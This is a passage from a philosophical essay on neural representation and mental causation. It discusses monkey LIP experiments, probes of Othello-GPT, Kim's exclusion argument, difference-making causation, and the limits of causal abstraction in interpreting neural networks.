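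Later experiments found a larger role for LIP. Yang Zhou and David Freedman (2019) found that inactivating it impaired decisions, especially when the stimulus, rather than the response targets, lay in the affected part of the visual field. Jeurissen and colleagues (2022) inactivated LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys. The monkeys' choices were biased at first, but the bias faded while the neurons were still inactive, both within a session and more gradually across sessions. Other areas had apparently compensated. Katz and colleagues had argued against several forms of compensation because their result was stable over trials and sessions.

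Silencing a brain area tests whether an animal can manage without it. The animal may normally use the area but rely on another when it is silenced. Stimulation avoids this problem. Pohl and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment in which stimulating LIP changed how quickly monkeys reported a direction of motion. LIP therefore probably contributes to these decisions, though less than its correlation with choice suggests.

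LIP's contribution is less clear. Pohl and colleagues take the stimulation experiment as evidence that LIP represents the strength of the sensory evidence. But the free-choice result is consistent with LIP helping to select where to look, and Zhou and Freedman's result is consistent with it helping to evaluate the stimulus. An intervention can show that later processes use a signal without showing what the signal represents.

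Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium* summarises a more general objection to Pohl and colleagues. Krakauer and Ramsey argue that scientists could explain and predict just as much by calling the activity a "causal mediator", something that lies between a stimulus and a response. Before calling it a representation, they would want evidence about how higher-level computations use it. Kenneth Aizawa, by contrast, replies to Pohl and colleagues that scientists need not rely on correlations at all, since they may posit unobserved states that explain behaviour, as they do elsewhere in brain science.

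Krakauer and Ramsey are right about the simplest experiments. If a monkey always responds to leftward motion by looking at the left target, "these neurons make the eyes go left" predicts the results as well as "these neurons represent leftward motion". Suppose the experimenter then changes the rule so that the monkey must look at the upper target in response to leftward motion, and stimulating the same neurons now makes it look up. Only the second description still holds. A defender of causal mediators could add the new rule to the causal story, but would have to add another for every further use of the signal. "Represents" is useful because it describes what these uses have in common.

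### What researchers mean by the word

Philosophers often assume that neuroscientists know what they mean by "representation". Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested this with a survey that 736 people completed. They analysed 520 of the responses, from 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Participants read about experiments that recorded the brain's response to faces and other stimuli. They then rated their agreement with six descriptions of the brain activity, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree): that it represented the stimulus, carried information about it, was about it, responded to it, processed it or identified it.

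A very large majority said that cognition involves representations. But neuroscientists and psychologists on average neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity in these examples represented the stimulus, and their answers clustered around the middle of the scale. They were more willing to say that the activity responded to the stimulus, processed it or carried information about it.

The survey consisted of four studies, each about a different property that a representation might need.

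| What the participants read | Result |
|---|---|
| The response came from a single neuron or from a whole area | Made little difference |
| The area responded only to faces, or also to houses | Psychologists were readier to say "represents" when it responded only to faces (p < 0.001). The effect was unclear for neuroscientists (p = 0.059) |
| The response only correlated with faces, or also belonged to a wider network | No detectable effect on "represents" |
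| An area that responds to faces responded once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to call this a misrepresentation |

Favela and Machery suggest that the concept of representation is imprecise and that scientists may not distinguish representations from natural signs. Philosophers generally agree that a state counts as a representation only if it could be wrong. A map can misrepresent a city, but smoke, a natural sign of fire, can't misrepresent fire.

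The third study seems to conflict with the view of Ramsey, Shea and Pohl and colleagues that use matters. But participants read only that the area belonged to a network involved in recognising faces, not that anyone had stimulated or silenced it, so a scientist who wants evidence from an intervention could reasonably have chosen the middle of the scale. Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, adds that the study concerned what the activity causes, not the purpose for which it evolved. He suggests repeating it with brain processes of different evolutionary ages. The fourth result is also hard to interpret, because a single response to a house might be noise. In a commentary with the same title as the original paper, the philosopher Andrew Richmond (2023) argues that the design does not suit its purpose and that the conclusion relies on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts.

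Favela and Machery consider reforming the concept of representation or eliminating it. In *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, a discussion published by Paul Middlebrooks (2025), Favela leans towards elimination. Machery has come to doubt that philosophers can reform scientific terms, because he finds few cases where the new meaning lasted. They also raise a third possibility, that a loose term may help different kinds of scientists talk to one another, as the word "gene" perhaps does in biology.

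Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa defend the ambiguity on different grounds, arguing that it would be unavoidable at this stage even if it had no benefits. Neuroscientists use the concept to try to explain how nervous systems perceive, remember and decide, and nobody yet knows whether successful explanations will refer to single neurons, networks or processes that unfold over time. A strict definition now might rule out the right answer. They therefore reject Ramsey's advice to exclude mere detectors, though they don't think every use of the concept is acceptable.

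This is a good reason to use the word loosely while looking for an explanation, but a weaker reason to do so when claiming to have found one. The philosopher Rosa Cao makes a similar point in the same discussion. She would let neuroscientists keep using the word for things that have little to do with mental representation, and objects only when they slide from one meaning to the other. For example, a scientist who has decoded a monkey's choice from LIP may say that LIP "represents" the choice, but she should not then conclude that she has explained how the monkey decides.

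### Egan's gloss

In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014) and her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), Frances Egan keeps the word "representation" but denies that there is a special representational relation between brain states and the world. On her account, a computational theory specifies the physical states that carry a representation, called vehicles, and the mathematical function the system computes by transforming them. The vehicles are real parts or processes of the brain. A scientist then adds content, called the gloss, to connect the computation with the outside world.

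The conflict model of the cingulate can be divided into theory and gloss. The theory includes the model's units, their levels of activity, the weights between them and the energy formula. The statement that one unit stands for saying "green" is part of the gloss.

Suppose a circuit behind the eye receives brightness values and computes where brightness changes most sharply. In our world such changes often occur at the edges of objects, so vision scientists say the circuit represents edges. If we moved the animal to a world where most sharp changes were shadows, the circuit would compute the same function, but scientists might say it represents shadows. Even in our world, nothing in the circuit determines whether it represents edges or sharp changes in brightness, and scientists may choose either description depending on what they want to explain. Egan concludes that no relation between the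 circuit's activity and the world fixes exactly what that activity represents.

The change of world is not a serious problem for Shea. On his account, content depends partly on the environment because an animal's success does. The circuit helps an animal avoid bumping into things only where sharp changes usually mark edges. He has more trouble choosing between descriptions in a single world. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which in its pond are mostly flies and mostly food. Its cells could represent small dark moving things, flies or food, and facts about what helps frogs survive may narrow the choice without settling it.

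If Egan is right, scientists don't have to explain how brain states come to be about things. But her view requires that vehicles be more secure than content, which Mace and Roskies deny in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*. Experimenters find a vehicle by looking for activity that correlates with what they take to be its content, such as a feature of a stimulus. They then revise both the vehicle and the content. For example, they may decide that the timing of the spikes matters as well as the rate, or that the vehicle is a population of neurons rather than a single cell. Mace and Roskies argue that if researchers can't identify vehicles without assigning content, it is arbitrary to count only the vehicles as part of the theory. Mace adds in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* that scientists often define vehicles loosely, as neurons, spikes, or electrical or chemical processes.

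We can't say which neurons belong to the vehicle without first saying what the signal is about. In the LIP experiments, if other areas compensated when LIP was silent, perhaps the vehicle was a signal spread over several areas, and silencing LIP removed only part of it. Likewise, Botvinick and colleagues chose which units to measure in the conflict model by what the units stood for.

Egan could answer that how scientists find a vehicle is separate from what the finished theory says about it. Mace and Roskies allow that a complete theory might describe some piece of neural tissue in purely causal language, but they regard leaving out the practice that produced the theory as a verbal manoeuvre. They have a strong case that neuroscientists can't work without assigning content, but this doesn't show that the content is a fact about the brain. Mace and Roskies suggest that the most promising view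 may be pragmatic about both vehicles and content. Their argument weakens Egan's halfway position more than it helps realists.

### Two defences of realism

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, defends what he calls a realist account of representational explanation without defining representation. In his view, talk of representation lets scientists use the structure of one thing as a model of another. His best example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical relationships. Researchers describe a pin that moves in a slot as representing an irregularity in the moon's motion. They can then use what they know about the moon to work out what the pin and slot do. The model may be right or wrong about the gears, whether or not the device represents the moon in a philosopher's sense.

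This explains how talk of representation can lead to discoveries, and it makes the accuracy of the resulting model objective. But the model is accurate because of the causal structure of the gears or the brain. Egan could accept nearly all of this, since she also thinks the structure is real and that descriptions of content help scientists understand it.

Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, argues that we should believe in representations if our best-supported theories need them. Thomson and Piccinini claim that neuroscientists now routinely observe representations, and Nanay argues that we should accept their existence because experimenters can manipulate them. Drayson replies that an electrode in a single neuron may let a scientist observe its activity, but not that the activity represents something, just as someone who sees puddles has evidence of rain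 but has not seen it rain. By Drayson's standard, stimulating MT supports realism about representations only to the extent that a theory that includes them explains the results better than one with causal mediators.

### "Mine" and "yours" in a game-playing network

Researchers can test these ideas more thoroughly in an artificial network. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. The network, Othello-GPT, learned to predict legal moves, although its training data included neither the board nor the rules.

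Li and colleagues first tried to read the colour of the disc on each square from the network's activations. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, got about 20% of squares wrong, while a more powerful probe got fewer than 2% wrong. When the researchers then changed the activations to fit a different board, the network mostly predicted moves that were legal on the new board, even if that board couldn't occur in a real game.

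Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023) then found that a linear probe worked very well when the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. The table shows why the first labels had failed.

| Disc on the square | Player to move | Relative label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine |
| Black | White | Yours |
| White | Black | Yours |
| White | White | Mine |

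If the four cases are equally common, a "mine" signal is present for half the black discs and half the white ones, so by itself it gives no information about whether a disc is black. Its sensitivity to colour is 0, or 1 if we also know whose turn it is. Pohl and colleagues discuss a signal of the same form and conclude that it represents the combination of two features but neither feature alone. A linear probe can't recover colour by adding a "mine" signal to a signal for whose turn it is, but a more powerful probe can recover it by combining them in another way. Nanda and colleagues also steered the network by adding directions for "mine" and "yours", and its predicted moves changed accordingly.

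This is some evidence that researchers can discover content, because they started with one description and the activations fitted another better. The successful steering matters because a good fit to a linear probe would not be enough, and Pohl and colleagues doubt that a representation must be readable by such a probe. The success with impossible boards also helps, because the assignment of content predicted what the network would do in situations it had never encountered. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) suggests that questions about representation are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction.

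Egan could still treat "mine" as a gloss. The network owns no discs, and "same colour as the next disc to be played" fits the evidence equally well. One could also describe the signal as a mathematical function of the list of moves, without mentioning a board. So the experiments rule out "black" as the label for this signal but don't establish a single correct one. A full realist would want them to, but if content depended only on researchers' interests, one would not expect the experiments to rule out any label.

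Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) looked for a larger structure in a language model by testing it for the structural features of a global workspace. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel, and a small amount of information at a time becomes available to all of them.

This kind of test bears on Ramsey's demand because it concerns how a system uses its states. Suppose a single state in a model helps it name a country's capital, translate the country's name and say which continent it is on. That state would be quite unlike a firing pin, since its effect would depend on the question. But the test would not settle whether the state represents France or "the country under discussion", because the same vector could reach the same later processes under either description. Structural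 evidence of a workspace can therefore support the claim that a model has real, widely used vehicles, which is the part of realism that Egan already accepts.

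## Whether a mental state causes anything that the activity does not

Suppose a pattern of activity in a driver's brain represents an obstacle in the road, and she brakes. We would normally say she braked because she believed something was ahead. But her neurons would have moved her foot whatever anyone called their activity, so it is hard to see what the belief caused that the activity did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* describes a common view that psychological explanation depends on mental causes. On this view, her belief could not explain why she braked if it had no effect on her body. Other philosophers think reasons can explain actions without causing them.

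### One state in many physical forms

In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) argued that psychology could have its own laws even if every event is physical. His main example came from economics. According to Gresham's law, when two kinds of money have the same official value, people spend the worse kind and keep the better. Every payment is a physical event, but people have paid with strings of shell beads, with dollar bills and by signing cheques. A physical description of all payments would be a long list joined by "or". Fodor thought it would be an accident "on a cosmic scale" if that list matched any kind of thing that physics recognises.

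Philosophers call it "multiple realisation" when physically different states can each be the same higher-level state. Fodor expected it in psychology too. A nervous system may achieve the same psychological end by different neural means at different times, and a computer might fit a psychological description without having neurons. He accepted that every mental event is a physical event, but denied that every mental kind must correspond to a neural kind.

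A reductionist could use the list itself and say that a belief is neural state 1 or neural state 2 or neural state 3. Fodor replied that joining laws with "or" does not always produce another law. It is a law that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat. But he did not think it was a law that either sunlight on plants or friction causes carbohydrates or heat. The combined statement is true, but testing it only on friction would provide no evidence about plants.

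Multiple realisation also helps explain why psychological laws have exceptions. A driver may believe there is an obstacle, want to stop and still fail to brake because her leg has gone numb. Physiology explains the lapse, and psychologists can keep the general rule. If they instead defined a separate kind of belief for every physical state, they might remove the exceptions but would also lose the generalisations they wanted to state.

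Fodor presented this as an empirical bet. In 1974, he saw no firm evidence for any but the crudest matches between types of mental and neural state. Better measurements could still reveal a neural property that all the realisations share. In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* (1999), Sober criticises the use of multiple realisation to show that physics cannot explain everything that higher-level sciences explain. Fodor's argument does allow physics to explain each case of braking, which makes the belief seem to cause nothing extra.

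### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into an argument. *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, by List and Menzies, gives a version that, applied to the driver, runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose the driver's belief causes her to brake.
2. Physical effects have sufficient physical causes, so some physical state of the driver is enough to make her brake.
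3. That physical state is the neural state that realises her belief. The belief supervenes on it, which means that the belief could not have been different without some physical difference.
4. The belief is not identical to that neural state, because other neural states could have realised the same belief.
5. If one property is sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes the effect. Kim called this the exclusion principle.
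6. So the belief does not cause her to brake, which contradicts the first step.

*What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023) explains that Kim still thought there are mental causes, and so rejected the view that they are physical in Fodor's loose sense without being reducible. If the belief were the neural state, it could cause whatever the neural state causes. But then we could not say that a driver with a different neural state had the same belief.

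The fifth step has some intuitive appeal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* states the principle more simply, as the claim that an event cannot have more than one sufficient cause. Some versions exempt cases such as two bullets that hit a victim at the same moment. A belief and the neural state that realises it differ from the two bullets because nobody could remove one and leave the other exactly as it was.

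By the same argument, the principle would also rule out firing rates as causes, because many different arrangements of molecules can realise the same firing rate. A neuroscientist therefore can't use the argument to replace beliefs with firing rates unless she can explain why it applies to beliefs but not to firing rates.

### The pigeon that pecks at red

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo answered Kim with the example of Sophie, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. The target's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, and being red supervenes on being scarlet, so by the exclusion principle the redness did not cause the peck. Yablo thought the redness, rather than the scarlet, was the cause, because Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson target. In his view, a cause should be proportional to its effect, including what the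 effect requires and leaving out what makes no difference.

List and Menzies turn this into a test. A property makes a difference to an effect if, among relevantly similar situations, the effect occurs in all that have the property and in none that lack it. They apply the test to a drug that cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more. A patient takes exactly 150 mg and recovers.

| Proposed cause | With it, does every patient recover? | Without it, does every patient stay ill? |
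|---|---|---|
| A dose above 50 mg | No, 100 mg fails | Yes |
| A dose of exactly 150 mg | Yes | No, 200 mg also works |
| A dose of at least 150 mg | Yes | Yes |

Only the last proposal meets both conditions. Likewise, if other neural states would also have realised the driver's belief and made her brake, her exact neural state does not meet the second condition, but her belief may meet both.

The philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected that requiring causes to be proportional to their effects makes too many causal claims false. Suppose a quantity Y equals 6 whenever X is 3 or 22. If X is 3, it seems true that this caused Y to be 6, even though 22 would have had the same result. James Woodward accepts the objection in *Proportionality* (2021) and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. On his account, it is false that Sophie pecked because the target was coloured,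 since she would not peck at a green one. The claim that she pecked because it was scarlet has a lesser fault, which is that it leaves out that other reds would have worked.

Woodward's version is more plausible, but it weakens the reply to Kim. If the scarlet of the target also caused the peck, then the driver's exact neural state also caused her to brake, and the belief is only a better cause to mention. The fact that Sophie would have pecked at crimson is not just a fact about language, and anyone who knows it can predict what she will do next. This counts against critics who go further than Woodward and treat proportionality as a fact about how people talk.

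The two sides also seem to mean different things by "cause". Kim thought a cause produces its effect, while List and Menzies think a cause makes a difference to whether the effect happens. If a cause has to produce its effect, the neurons are the natural place to look for it, and List and Menzies have not shown otherwise. But knowing what would have changed a behaviour is usually more useful for explaining it.

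List and Menzies take an example from Woodward. Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in monkeys' parietal reach region, an area that encodes plans to reach. From these recordings, a program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% by chance. The recordings were average firing rates, and many different sequences of spikes produce the same average. List and Menzies argue that the monkey's intention is a better candidate for the cause of the reach than the exact sequence of spikes. But the average firing rate ignores the same details, and "average firing rate" is not a mental term, so proportionality favours a coarser cause here without giving a reason to call it an intention.

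### A car that brakes

Suppose a self-driving car has two units that respond to its camera, and each takes the value 0, 1 or 2. The car brakes when their sum is at least 2.

| | Unit 2 at 0 | Unit 2 at 1 | Unit 2 at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit 1 at 0** | Drives on | Drives on | Brakes |
| **Unit 1 at 1** | Drives on | Brakes | Brakes |
| **Unit 1 at 2** | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |

Six of the nine patterns make the car brake. We will say that in those six the car is in the state "obstacle believed ahead", leaving open for now whether so simple a machine could believe anything.

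On one occasion the pattern is (1, 1) and the car brakes. Eight other patterns are possible. The car brakes in five of them and drives on in three, so we cannot infer whether it would have braked just from knowing that the pattern would have been different. If we instead change the belief variable from "yes" to "no", the car must be in one of the three patterns in which it drives on. The belief therefore meets both of List and Menzies's conditions, while the exact pattern fails the second.

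Nobody can switch the belief off while holding the pattern at (1, 1), because the belief consisted of that pattern on that occasion. Experimenters normally hold other possible causes fixed, but they need not hold the pattern fixed, because it is not a separate cause. A test that required them to do so would rule out every higher-level cause. *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (Woodward, 2011) argues that a property can be a cause even though it supervenes on another. On Woodward's interventionist account, roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first from outside would change the second.

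The philosopher Larry Shapiro accepts this kind of answer to Kim, but in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion* he argues that Woodward, List and Menzies were wrong to bring in multiple realisation. The intervention would indeed work equally well if only one pattern could realise the belief. But multiple realisation matters for a different reason. It allows intervening on the belief to have different results from intervening on the exact pattern.

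A defender of the lower level can reply that the comparison was unfair, because she would explain the braking by the whole table of nine patterns, not by whether the pattern was exactly (1, 1). The table contains all the information in the belief variable. She is right, and by Woodward's standard her table omits nothing. Woodward answers that nobody ever has the complete physical description, but this works better for brains than for artificial networks, where software can record every unit. The difficulty in a network is the table's size, since 1,000 units with three values each would need 3 to the power of 1,000 rows, a number with 478 digits. To use such a table, she would have to find out which differences between rows matter, and in the car's case she would rediscover the division into six patterns and three.

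She could then describe that division as "the sum is at least 2". This description picks out the same six patterns as "obstacle believed ahead", so it passes the same tests. The mental description adds only content, by connecting the six patterns to obstacles, and that does not add a second cause of the car's braking.

### When the exact pattern matters

Now suppose the engineers add a fault check. If the two units disagree, the car treats this as a sensor failure, and if both are at 2, it treats this as glare flooding the camera. It drives on in either case. A dashboard warning light still comes on whenever the sum is at least 2, so "obstacle believed ahead" remains a good description of what the six patterns have in common.

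The belief no longer explains the braking. The car drives on in five of the six patterns, so the belief fails List and Menzies's first condition. The exact pattern meets both conditions, because the car brakes only at (1, 1). The belief still explains the warning light. A higher-level state can therefore be the right cause of one effect but not of another in the same machine.

List and Menzies also describe cases in which both levels make a difference. Suppose that in ordinary traffic an obstacle always produces (1, 1), and that the other five patterns occur only after a breakdown. If we ignore breakdowns because they are not relevantly similar to ordinary traffic, then the car brakes whenever it has the belief and drives on whenever it lacks it. The same is true of the pattern (1, 1). The belief and the exact pattern therefore both make a difference, so even a version of the exclusion principle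 stated in terms of difference-making is false here. List and Menzies conclude that the principle is true of some systems and false of others, whereas Kim took it to follow from the concept of a cause.

Their answer depends on which situations we treat as relevantly similar, and they allow that people may specify these in different ways. But once an engineer has said whether she is asking about ordinary traffic or about every state the circuit could be in, the table determines the answer.

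The lower level also gives the better explanation when the effect is more detailed than the belief. If the force on the brakes equals the sum of the two values, "obstacle believed ahead" explains why the car braked but not why it braked twice as hard at (2, 2) as at (1, 1).

### Copying a value from one run into another

Researchers who study networks have turned these comparisons into a formal test. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match the model's variables to parts of the network so that interventions on the model have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network. In the car's case, the simple model has one inner variable, "obstacle believed ahead", and one rule, to brake when that variable is true.

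The usual intervention is an interchange. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. She then repeats the base run, but replaces an internal value with its value from the source run. She does the same in the simple model and checks whether the two outputs agree. The share of cases in which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Suppose she guesses that the original car, without the fault check, keeps its belief in unit 1. In one case, the base is an empty road with pattern (0, 0), and the source is an obstacle with pattern (1, 1). Copying unit 1 from the source produces (1, 0), and the car drives on. In the simple model, copying the belief from the source makes the car brake, so the outputs disagree. Over all 81 pairs of patterns, the outputs agree in 57, or 70%. This is only slightly better than a car that always braked, which would score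 67% because the simple model's output is "brake" in 54 of the pairs.

If she copies both units, she gets all 81 right, but only because she has replaced everything the brakes depend on. For a better test, she can isolate the belief by rewriting the two values as their sum and difference, copying only the sum from the source, and converting back.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
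| Base, empty road | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Source, lorry ahead | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Base after copying the sum | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | −1 |

The car now brakes, as the simple model predicts, and all 81 pairs agree again. This time the researcher has shown that the sum carries the belief and that the difference does not matter.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use the term "alignment map" for a reversible translation like the one from two units to a sum and a difference. In a large network nobody knows the right translation in advance, so researchers train one until the interchanges give the results that the simple model predicts. Whether the test succeeds therefore depends on which translations they allow.

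### When any program fits

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had raised a similar problem about physical objects. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary object implements every program of a certain simple kind. One such program alternates between two states, A, B, A, B. A rock warming slightly in the sun passes through four different physical states in the same period. If we define A as "the first or the third state" and B as "the second or the fourth", the rock goes through the program's steps in order.

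Fodor allowed a long and miscellaneous list of physical states to realise one higher-level state, and cited Putnam's remark that equivalent machines can be made of practically anything. Putnam's rock example shows that if there are no limits on the list, even a rock could count as running a program, so if running a program were enough for having a belief, rocks would have beliefs.

The usual reply is that a program also determines what would have happened in other circumstances. Nothing about the rock would make a state on the list for A lead to one on the list for B if the sun went behind a cloud. But we could predict from the table that the car would have driven on if its pattern had been (0, 1). Interchange interventions test this kind of claim, so causal abstraction seems safe from Putnam's argument.

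Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be as complicated as we like, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, at least for the interchanges that researchers normally use. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always leave different activations at every layer, that each layer has some pattern of activity that leads to each possible output, that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and that it performs the task correctly.

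For example, suppose someone claims that our car first classifies the obstacle as a lorry or not, and brakes for lorries by a separate rule. The car has no state that distinguishes lorries from cows. But if its camera feeds a larger network in which every scene leaves its own trace, a complicated map that contains all the information about lorries can identify the scene from that trace and look up whether it contained one. When an interchange requires the car to brake, the map supplies some pattern that makes it brake.

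Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, the network reads a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and it has to supply the name "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one inner variable, which records the order of the two names. The two smallest language models they tried never learned the task, but complex maps could still align them with the algorithm. The maps scored 100% even on models with random weights.

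In a second task, the network saw four lists of numbers and had to say whether the first two matched each other if and only if the last two did. With simple, linear maps, the algorithm's variables were much harder to find in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which could suggest that the network no longer used them there. The results with complex maps didn't support that conclusion, because two of the three algorithms fitted almost perfectly at every layer. The third algorithm stayed at about 50% with every map. The researchers suspect that their maps were still too weak for it. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a map exists but not that anyone can find it.

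### Many explanations for one small network

Trouble can also arise without complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. This can be computed in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so Méloux and colleagues could search it thoroughly for explanations.

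They first looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that can do the task with everything else removed, and found 85 that did it perfectly. They then interpreted each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that passed the interchange test perfectly. Both algorithms fitted, in 159 ways altogether.

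A single unit can support more than one interpretation because someone has to decide which activity levels count as "true". Suppose a unit adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. If 1 and 2 both count as true, the unit computes "or". If only 2 does, it computes "and". Either interpretation can hold if we can interpret the later units in a way that fits it.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to about four gates. The researchers could not search a large network completely, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few small layers of one that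 distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

These explanations are incompatible by Méloux and colleagues' definition, which covers any two explanations that give different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Some pairs of explanations that are incompatible in this sense may still both be true, just as a driver can brake for both a red light and a child in the road when either would have been enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "overdetermination" for networks with several pathways that are each sufficient, and "underspecification" for cases in which the data are not enough to determine which explanation is correct. Running a circuit by itself also shows only that it could do the task, and the full network may rely on something else.

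### Simple mappings, new inputs and richer interventions

The most common remedy is to allow only simple mappings, usually linear ones. In the experiment with Juana and Kristi, linear maps scored close to perfect only after a network was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed how well the network itself did the task. We would want both results from a test of what the network has learned. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. These maps also sometimes scored higher than the network itself, which suggests that even they can learn part of the task.

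Simple mappings can also miss a real state. In the car with the fault check, only (1, 1) causes braking. That pattern lies midway between (0, 0) and (2, 2), so any weighted sum of the two units gives it a score midway between theirs. No single cut-off can then separate it from both. A researcher who allowed only a weighted sum and a cut-off would conclude that the car had no such state.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear form in an ordinarily trained language model, although small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do contain such variables. Neuroscientists also tend to use linear mappings between brain recordings and models, and they disagree about whether these are too permissive or too strict. When simple mappings fail, the reason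 may only be that the researcher started with the wrong variable, as in the Othello network, where the variables that worked were "mine" and "yours".

A second remedy is to test the map on new inputs. A map that has memorised which scenes contain lorries will fail on a new scene. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complex map on one set of names and tested it on another, its score was low. Testing on new inputs is a better safeguard than limiting complexity, because it rules out memorising without assuming anything about how networks store information. It is not enough alone, since some of their complex maps worked on new examples of a familiar kind. It also helps little with "exclusive or", which has only four possible inputs apart from noise.

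A third remedy for overdetermination is to use more varied and targeted interventions, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. For example, one explanation of the original car is that it brakes when the sum of the units is at least 2, and another is that it brakes when either unit is at least 2 or both are at least 1. These explanations agree on all nine patterns. But if an engineer sets the units to 1.5 and 0.6, the first predicts that the car will brake and the second that it will drive on.

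But the camera never produces 1.5 and 0.6. The engineer would learn from the result how the circuit is built, but perhaps not how it works on the road, because an unnatural setting can activate a pathway that is normally dormant. Researchers have found illusions of this kind in language models. The test that copied the sum also created the pattern (0.5, 1.5), which the car would never reach by itself. An intervention is therefore most convincing when it keeps the network close to states that it enters naturally, but rival explanations are most likely to agree about those states.

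Méloux and colleagues discuss whether we need a single explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but make the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to know when the car will brake can likewise use either explanation. Someone who says the car has a belief about obstacles is making a stronger claim. If another explanation predicts the effects of the same interventions equally well and contains no state that stands for obstacles, she needs a further reason to prefer her own.

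## Beliefs in artificial networks

The imaginary car had at most one belief, but a person has thousands, and only a few of them seem to matter for any one thing she does. If a network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, it is hard to see how a single belief could be the reason for anything it does. Three philosophers raised this problem in 1990 about a network with 21 units.

### Sixteen propositions in one set of weights

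Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, then people have no beliefs. They did not claim that memory works that way, and they expected some defenders of belief to conclude that, since people have beliefs, memory does not work like these networks.

In their view, everyday psychology assumes propositional modularity, meaning that beliefs are separate states, that each has a meaning, and that each can cause things by itself. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In their other example, the butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. If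 he concludes that the butler is lying, everyday psychology assumes that there is a fact about whether he inferred it from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

Ramsey and colleagues then built Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", as patterns over the inputs, and trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, although neither was in the training set.

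Network A has 68 weights if every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Many weights contribute to each answer, and each weight helps to store many propositions. An older kind of model stores every proposition as a labelled node, so a researcher can delete "Cats have paws" without changing the others, or check whether a search reached that node. Ramsey and colleagues thought it made no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition had played a part in Network A's answer.

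Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network, Network B, on the same propositions plus one more. Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no part of it corresponded to the added proposition. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but the researchers could find nothing else the two had in common that would support a scientific law. Everyday psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group, but if they were described as networks, they would have too little in common to form one.

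A theory can be badly wrong about something that exists, as Ptolemy's was about how the planets move. Ramsey and colleagues thought beliefs would be more like caloric, the nonexistent fluid that scientists once identified with heat, because nothing in the network resembles a belief closely enough to be one. They admitted that such comparisons are a matter of judgement.

### Replies to the 1990 argument

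As Ramsey and colleagues said, their argument applies only if the network is a theory of psychology. If it instead describes how a brain carries out some psychological process, the jumble is what Fodor expected, since he thought many different physical states could realise one belief. Ramsey and colleagues noted that some builders of networks saw their models as rivals to older psychological theories. But a network's success at judging propositions would not show which kind of model it was.

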